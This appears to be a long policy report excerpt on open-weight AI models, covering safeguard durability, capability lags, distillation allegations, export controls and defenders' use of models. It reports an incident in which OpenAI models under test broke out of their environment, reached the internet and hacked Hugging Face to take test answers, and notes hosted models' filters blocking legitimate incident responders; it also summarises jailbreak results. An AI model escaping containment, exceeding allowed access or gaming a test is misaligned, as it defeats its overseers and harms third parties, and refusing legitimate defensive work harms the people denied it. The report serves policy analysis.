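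CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found more mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks did little to change this and often made the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

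GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to refuse requests that sounded malicious. It helped build exploits, which can be legitimate security work, when nobody mentioned a harmful purpose. SaferAI's finding is therefore accurate for the tasks it tested, but GLM-5.2 does refuse some dangerous requests.

Neither test measured tamper resistance, because both used the official version of the model. For exploit building, the model had hardly any safeguard to remove. GLM-5.3 had a similar weakness, since simple techniques got past its safeguards in at least 64 percent of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests.

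More refusals would have made GLM-5.2 less useful to casual attackers and some defenders, but would have done little to stop anyone who could modify it. Closed models have weak refusals too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair the versions that everyone uses.

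### What would count as good enough

Developers have published little evidence about how durable their safeguards are. *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models released in 2025. For six models, the documentation mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training meant to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test of deliberate modification. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot rely on undocumented safeguards.

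The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards a key gap in the evidence. A useful test would give independent experts the weights, a realistic budget and several months. They should be free to combine different kinds of tampering, give the model scientific papers and connect it to search tools. They would report how much money, data and expert time their best attack required, because it is hard to tell from the number of training steps who could carry it out.

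How much a safeguard must cost to remove depends on whether attackers share their work. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a model, and 95 of them can spend $1,000 each while the other five can spend $100,000 each. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop the 95 poorer groups if every group worked alone. If one of the five richer groups published its modified version, the safeguard would stop nobody. A developer that worries mainly about beginners therefore still has to plan for the most capable group that might share its modified model.

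The strongest result would be that removing the safeguard costs about as much as building an equally capable model without it, so attackers would gain almost nothing from downloading the weights. A weaker result could still justify a release if no group likely to share its work could afford to remove the safeguard, or if removing it took long enough for defenders to prepare.

Testers would also have to show in trials with people that the best modified version gives little dangerous help. The safeguard would be good enough for a particular release if that version added little to what attackers could already do and the total risk stayed within an agreed limit.

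Testers should also check that the safeguard leaves the model useful in related subjects, such as medicine or ordinary programming, and repeat the safety tests after harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed the fine-tuning check, but they would fail the full test because further training combined with a passage supplied to the model defeated every safeguard.

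## How fast frontier capabilities reach open weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights keeps the model's capabilities from attackers only until another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate how long this takes by measuring capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. Much of the variation comes from which test researchers use and how they count the time.

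### How the UK institute calculated a lag

To calculate a lag, a researcher finds the earliest closed model that did about as well as an open model on the same test, then subtracts its release date from the open model's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released.

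AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Those two models came out in early February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, a lag of about four months.

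AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so on this test the lag was almost seven months.

AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or could not carry out a long plan. If planning was the problem, more training on long tasks of any kind might shorten the lag.

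DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not the best at hacking even when it was new.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. But it warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose hacking abilities were an unusually large advance. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only cyber skills.

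The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who waits a few months may therefore get similar ability at a much lower price, and can afford more attempts.

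### Why one model has several lags

CAISI, the US institute, found that GLM-5.2 had cyber skills similar to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the general lag was six months.

CAISI combined the results of many tests with item response theory, a method originally developed for human exams. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

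**p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)**

A computer program finds the scores that best fit all the results. CAISI then plots ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91 percent chance. This allows researchers to compare models that took different tests. However, a single score also averages out a model's strengths and weaknesses, which for GLM-5.2 were considerable (all scores in percent):

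| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Public software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Unpublished software problems (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models. PortBench, the unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, shows a much larger gap than the public one. Part of the reason may be that developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

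*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, uses a general index from Artificial Analysis and arrives at a shorter lag than CAISI. Together, these comparisons give GLM-5.2 lags that range from two months to seven:

| Comparison | Similar closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
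| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined general tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The lag most relevant to misuse is the one on the test that most resembles what the attacker wants to do. An attacker planning a long intrusion into a company would have found GLM-5.2 further behind the frontier than its general scores suggest.

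### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on another Artificial Analysis index, designed to stay consistent over time. For each open model, he looked for the first day on which a closed model with an equal or higher score was publicly available.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, matched Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag is counted to the present, so it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 on 3 December.

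The same difference explains most of the gap between CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's cyber lag, around four months, and Barry's, six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind Barry's figure in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October to those releases gives six to seven months. But Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, about four months after GPT-5.5 came out, so the lag at release was close to CAISI's estimate. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

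Raschka's three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro measures its lag in general ability. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the model's training, so the model's lag in cyber capabilities could be considerably longer.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up overall. AISI found that their lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average lag in general capabilities rose slightly, from around three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

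None of these methods can measure how far ahead the best closed model is today, because no open model has matched it yet. They also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag from when an ability was first built may be longer.

The difference in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If task length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks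 about 2.8 times as long.

### Methods and chips

Companies can follow the leaders quickly partly because much of the knowledge they need is public. Webster traces the current era of language models to a 2017 Google paper that any developer could read. Companies that release open weights often publish technical reports too, which help other companies reuse successful methods and avoid failed ones.

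Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model in 2025 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's general index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. These figures are estimates, and they do not show how much of the saving came from published methods, DeepSeek's own inventions or copying from other models.

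Chips are still a constraint. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this large disadvantage, but nobody knows how close they would be with more chips.

A shortage of chips may even encourage companies to publish weights. Webster points out that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer still gets attention.

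### Distillation and the 2026 allegations

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to answer similarly. For a difficult programming task, the answer may include every step the stronger model took, which is more useful for training than the finished program alone. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

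American companies and officials made a series of accusations in 2026:

- **February.** Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relay the figures from the Wall Street Journal.
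- **June.** In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not answered Global Times' request for comment when the article appeared.
- **July.** The Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports China's reply that its AI sector had progressed independently.
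- **September.** The National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, and Anthropic separately named seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports.

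China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The spokesperson also said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too. This argument is about whether distillation is wrong, so it could be correct even if the allegations were true.

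Independent researchers disputed the July accusation, saying they saw no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own customers' accounts, so they are well placed to detect large distillation campaigns. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the account records.

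Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show how much distillation shortens the lag. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. If the answers to the 16 million prompts in the February figures averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total roughly 16 billion tokens, about 3 percent of what researchers used to train each of the small *Deep Ignorance* models. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but fine-tuning needs much less data, and that many tokens of good examples could considerably improve a model's programming or its handling of long tasks.

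If open models depend heavily on distillation, they should take longer to match closed models that few people can use. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, which should have made it hard to distil. GLM-5.3 still came close to it at building exploits by late August. This is some evidence that Chinese developers can reach that level without distilling the model that reached it first, though they could have learned from other closed models on sale at the time. A comparison of many restricted and unrestricted models would be stronger evidence.

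### Having the weights and being able to run them

Kimi K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the kinds of chip on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 20 of them. Webster writes that the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

Most users do not need to buy any of this. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 20 would cost $60 an hour, and sharing a hosted model with other customers is cheaper still, as AISI's prices show. The cost of hardware therefore matters less for whether attackers can use a large model than for whether they can use it in private:

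| How someone runs a very large open model | Approximate cost | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company's API | Dollars per task or less | The host, which can see the requests |
| On rented chips | Tens of dollars an hour | The cloud company, which at least knows who pays |
| On their own chips | Up to millions of dollars | Nobody outside |

Only well-funded groups, such as states and large companies, can easily get complete privacy with the largest models. The other two options are not necessarily safe, because hosts don't always look for misuse and criminals can pay with stolen accounts, but these options give governments and companies some chance to intervene.

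The remaining obstacle, the need for a server, is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Within a few months, a capability reaches people who can rent a server, and within about a year it may reach people with a good home computer. Epoch's finding is more than a year old and concerns general performance, so it may not apply to long cyberattacks.

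### Is one developer's restraint pointless?

Some writers argue that withholding a capable model is pointless because others will soon publish one like it. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 security newsletter from Risky Business, discusses a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the newsletter, which endorses their view, the agencies believe that nobody can limit powerful hacking capabilities to benign users any longer.

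The measured lags support the prediction that similar open models will follow, but not the conclusion that the debate was already moot in June. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time, scored 21 percent in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Open models did not come close until late August. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. That head start lasted between four and five months, and its value depended on what defenders did with the time.

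The effect of restraint also depends on who is holding back. The relevant quantity is T in the formula for net harm, the number of months by which a release brings unguarded access forward. T is not the same as the capability lag. It runs from the release of an open model to the day when someone else would have published an equally capable one:

- **A frontier developer.** If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had them at least four months before GLM-5.3. T would have been large.
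- **The leading open developer.** Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3, which did better on the same cyber tests, on 27 July. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed that level of ability by about six weeks at most, assuming that Moonshot kept to its schedule.
- **A developer behind the open frontier.** When Amazon published Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost a month with a higher general score. Withholding Ergo would have delayed general capability very little, if at all.

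The argument that restraint is futile is therefore strong for Amazon, weaker for Z.ai and, if a four-month delay is worth having, wrong for Anthropic. Supporters sometimes apply it to all three companies.

These estimates leave out how one release affects the next. Published weights give other developers a finished base model to train further and a source of outputs that nobody can cut off. A frontier developer that published its weights could therefore speed up the developers behind it, and T would understate the consequences.

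The prediction that others will release anyway also depends on a small number of companies. Of the 324 open models on the web page mentioned above, only 23 advanced the open frontier when they came out. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing and the American ones had carried on as before, Ergo would have been the best remaining model in Raschka's comparison, and the general lag on 3 December would have been six months instead of three. The lag would have been longer still if the American developers had stopped too.

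### China's choices

Webster is certain that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

The Chinese government has reasons to allow such releases. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a final decision in favour of open weights, but Webster points out that the second of Xi's four themes was security and control. He thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

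Webster thinks Beijing is most likely to close its models because of a cyber threat to China's own interests. People often predict that it will do so once dissidents can use them, but he doubts this because the government already monitors the platforms on which anyone would have to organise, and the hardware for the best models is expensive.

Since then, there have been signs of more caution. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to allow for safety testing. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. In October, Moonshot held back cyber training from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the government proposed export restrictions on the largest models.

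These steps are small, but they count against the claim that Chinese developers will publish everything they build regardless of the danger. Z.ai delayed its release by 11 days, and the model it then published was still the most capable open model for cyberattacks that CAISI had tested.

### What export controls can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights and lose control of them, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints. For the United States, these chokepoints differ in how much they affect the lag between frontier capabilities and open weights.

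**Chips and chipmaking equipment** are physical goods that a few companies make, so governments can restrict them. Restrictions limit how many large models Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. The effect is slow because developers keep the chips they already have. A shortage may also give them another reason to publish weights.

The US government can also restrict **access to closed models**, as its June order against Anthropic showed. This could make distillation harder, but with serious drawbacks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that both Claude models were offline worldwide for 18 days. It argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and showed customers that the US government could shut off American AI.

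The weights of American open models are harder to control without ending open release altogether. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which is incompatible with letting anyone download a model. It also argues that such rules would hold back American developers without doing much about foreign risks or misuse at home. The claim about foreign risks is convincing for models that already have an equally capable foreign competitor. For an American model well ahead of every open one, controls imposed before release could delay attackers' access by months.

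American export controls cannot reach the weights of Chinese models once they are online. In 2026 some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press, and Nvidia and others campaigned against the idea. Washington can restrict who in the United States hosts or uses these models, but attackers elsewhere would still have them. China's new registration rules apply before a company publishes, so as long as the best open models are Chinese, Beijing has more direct control than Washington over how far open weights lag the frontier.

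## What open weights give defenders and safety researchers

In July 2026, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which according to Axios wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". That position combines three claims: defenders need capable models, they need to hold the weights themselves, and they gain more from a release than attackers do. If a company finds flaws in its software with a closed model, that is evidence for the first claim but against the second. In the formula for net harm, d is the defenders' gain, and it excludes anything they could have done as well with a closed model.

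### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could build exploits. To measure their full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses on its public service. OpenAI (2026) says the test environment had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, broke into other machines on OpenAI's research network and eventually reached one with an internet connection.

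They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the site's servers and collected login credentials. They moved through several internal systems over a weekend and took test solutions from the production database. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, says they were inside for about two and a half days.

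Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. It contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

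The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose models had attacked it, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

People quickly cited the case in the wider dispute. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told her that they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more cautious in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready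 on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Whether trusted access would have been enough

The case is good evidence that defenders need capable models and that a closed provider's filters can block defenders with ordinary accounts in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that they need the weights, because a provider can relax its filters for customers it trusts. OpenAI already had a trusted access programme for cybersecurity but added Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had been in the programme beforehand, its staff might have analysed the log just as quickly with a closed model.

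Anthropic expanded its own programme in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers. The most restricted, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. In a 50-task cyber test, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for Defense Access and none for Red Team Access, which also covers authorised practice attacks. Blocking 46 may be right if those tasks involve attacking someone. But investigators' logs also contain many attack commands, so a company should test the tier on realistic logs before relying on it.

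GLM-5.2 had some advantages that even good trusted access would have lacked. The log referred to live credentials, and with GLM-5.2 none of them left Hugging Face's systems. This mattered more than the staff could have known, because the intruding models belonged to a company whose API an investigator might well have used. A provider or government can also withdraw a closed model, as happened to two Claude models in June.

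Smaller teams may not have applied for special access before they need it. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, including one for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

Running a model privately also costs money. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3, which shares a base model with GLM-5.2, as 320 billion parameters. Holding the weights in memory at one byte each would take three Nvidia H200 chips. Most medium-sized companies could rent those, but few small ones will have them ready when an attack begins.

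GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the best closed models at the time, but it was good enough. The case therefore supports having a competent open model available much more than it supports releasing each more capable one, unless investigating newer attacks requires newer models.

### Two ways to give defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to a later survey that covered only some of them.

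Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by 11 days, which gave its security partners a much shorter head start. Axios reported that the company also meant to use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards.

| | Project Glasswing | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got access first | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June | Selected security partners |
| Time before anyone could download a similar model | About four and a half months | 11 days |
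| Flaws | At least 129,000 verified by the end of July | 2,436 reported across 269 projects |
| Access afterwards | Through Anthropic, with conditions | Anyone can download the weights |

Comparing the two approaches by the number of flaws found is unfair. Glasswing's partners searched their own code for months, while Z.ai's total covers its GLM models generally, so it can't all be attributed to the 11 days. Z.ai's partners also had little time to repair anything before attackers could use the same model. But the release made the weights available to every defender in the world, including those Anthropic would never have selected.

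Restricted access reached few defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but the company had given access to about 200 organisations. Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months later. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged in September that such models "have now arrived".

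Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that gives customers the benefit of Mythos 5 without direct access to it, and a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source security. These could replace open weights for finding flaws in one's own code, but they would not obviously help someone investigate a break-in.

People also disagree about how much defenders need the newest model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital describes two attempts to match Mythos with a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools, files and memory. The researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings using older Claude models, and the start-up Aisle claims to have matched or exceeded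 its findings in some programs using widely available and open models. However, Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model probably explains only part of the increase.

### How many flaws were fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for the open-source projects that it scans itself, separately from the partners' own software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

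| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2 percent of all possible flaws. The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without outside review. The percentages are low partly because many reports were recent, and they may miss some fixes because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the main obstacle is a shortage of people. Volunteers look after much of this software, and some asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

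A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's headline count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The two counts differ, but by either one, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws.

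The quality of the reports is also uneven. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of these flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Many exaggerated reports can make defence worse by taking up time that people could spend repairing serious flaws.

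Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws, and Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did not have to persuade an outside volunteer to act. The value of a head start therefore depends on who maintains the software as well as on how good the model is.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed model finds a large set of flaws on its first day, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every three months. These numbers are invented. After t months, the share still open is 0.5<sup>t/3</sup>. The table shows the result for Z.ai's delay and for the two ends of the UK institute's estimate of the cyber lag:

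| Time before attackers get a similar model | Flaws still open | Systems with two flaws that still have at least one open | Systems with ten flaws that still have at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 4 months | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 7 months | 20% | 36% | 89% |

The extra three months between the last two rows halve the number of unfixed flaws. This greatly helps a system that had only one or two flaws, but one that had ten remains almost as easy to enter, because an attacker needs only one. The last two columns assume that defenders fix flaws independently. If they fix the most dangerous ones first, a head start helps more than the table shows.

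The hypothetical rate, with half of the remaining flaws fixed every three months, is probably too optimistic for volunteer-run software. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed reports, in addition to others that experts had checked. At that rate, maintainers would have fixed about 800 of the unreviewed ones by 2 November. Anthropic knew of only 629 fixes in total, including those for later reports. False reports and unannounced fixes could explain some of the shortfall.

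### Who gains more from the same model

A capable model speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits, which is much of an attacker's work. A defender also has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that does not break anything, distribute it and get people to install it. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers exploit flaws less than a day after public disclosure on average, while organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. The first figure covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, and they ignore most, but defenders are far too slow to fix the ones they do exploit. In one ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig documented in July, an AI agent rewrote its own exploit code in 31 seconds.

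Defenders' advantages take longer to matter. They can search source code and internal networks that outsiders cannot see, and check new software before anyone uses it. One repair can protect millions of users. Aspen Digital adds that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, but these help only if someone knows how to use them. Anthropic expects a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly, followed by much safer software. If that is right, a release can favour attackers in its first year and defenders later, and supporters and opponents of release may disagree partly because they are considering different periods.

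An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on improving security. That is sound advice for the long run, but delaying bad actors' access is still useful because improving security takes time.

Records of attacks do not yet settle the question. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or most may never have been useful to attackers. The article *GLM-5.3* relays Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The model had been out for only six weeks by then, so the lack of reports is weak evidence.

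### Why biology is different

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer. Scientists have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, even with exceptional funding and years of earlier research to draw on. Dealing with a whole class of possible pathogens could take years, as Amodei fears.

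If defenders needed three years instead of three months to halve the remaining weaknesses, 93 percent would remain after four months and 87 percent after seven, so a head start of that length would achieve very little. Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are faster, but they depend more on suppliers and governments than on who holds a model's weights.

The case for giving defenders weights is also weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, so no developer can vet every defender. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines or treatments, and a developer could plausibly give most of them trusted access. Some would still want weights to protect patient data or fine-tune a model on their own experiments, but they could often use a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge or receive a more capable one under contract.

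### Research that needs the weights

AISI says that certain kinds of safety research require access to weights, including some of the work of its own Model Transparency team. Other kinds need only a cooperative developer:

| Research | What it requires | What a closed developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether clever wording gets past refusals | Sending many requests | An account that permits such tests |
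| Measuring how much a model helps people | A model without filters | An account with the filters off |
| Studying how a model works internally | Recording and changing the numbers inside it | Remote tools or supervised work on the developer's premises |
| Testing tamper resistance | Retraining and editing the weights freely | A copy on the developer's servers, where the developer can see and limit the attacks |
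| Repeating an experiment years later | The same weights | A promise to keep the old model available |

AI companies switched off their safety classifiers for the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, which shows that companies can give researchers access to models without these safeguards. Tamper resistance is harder to study through such access. Dombrowski and colleagues could compare models of many sizes with and without their safeguards because the developers had published the weights. A closed developer could allow the same experiment, but it would choose the researchers and might restrict what they published.

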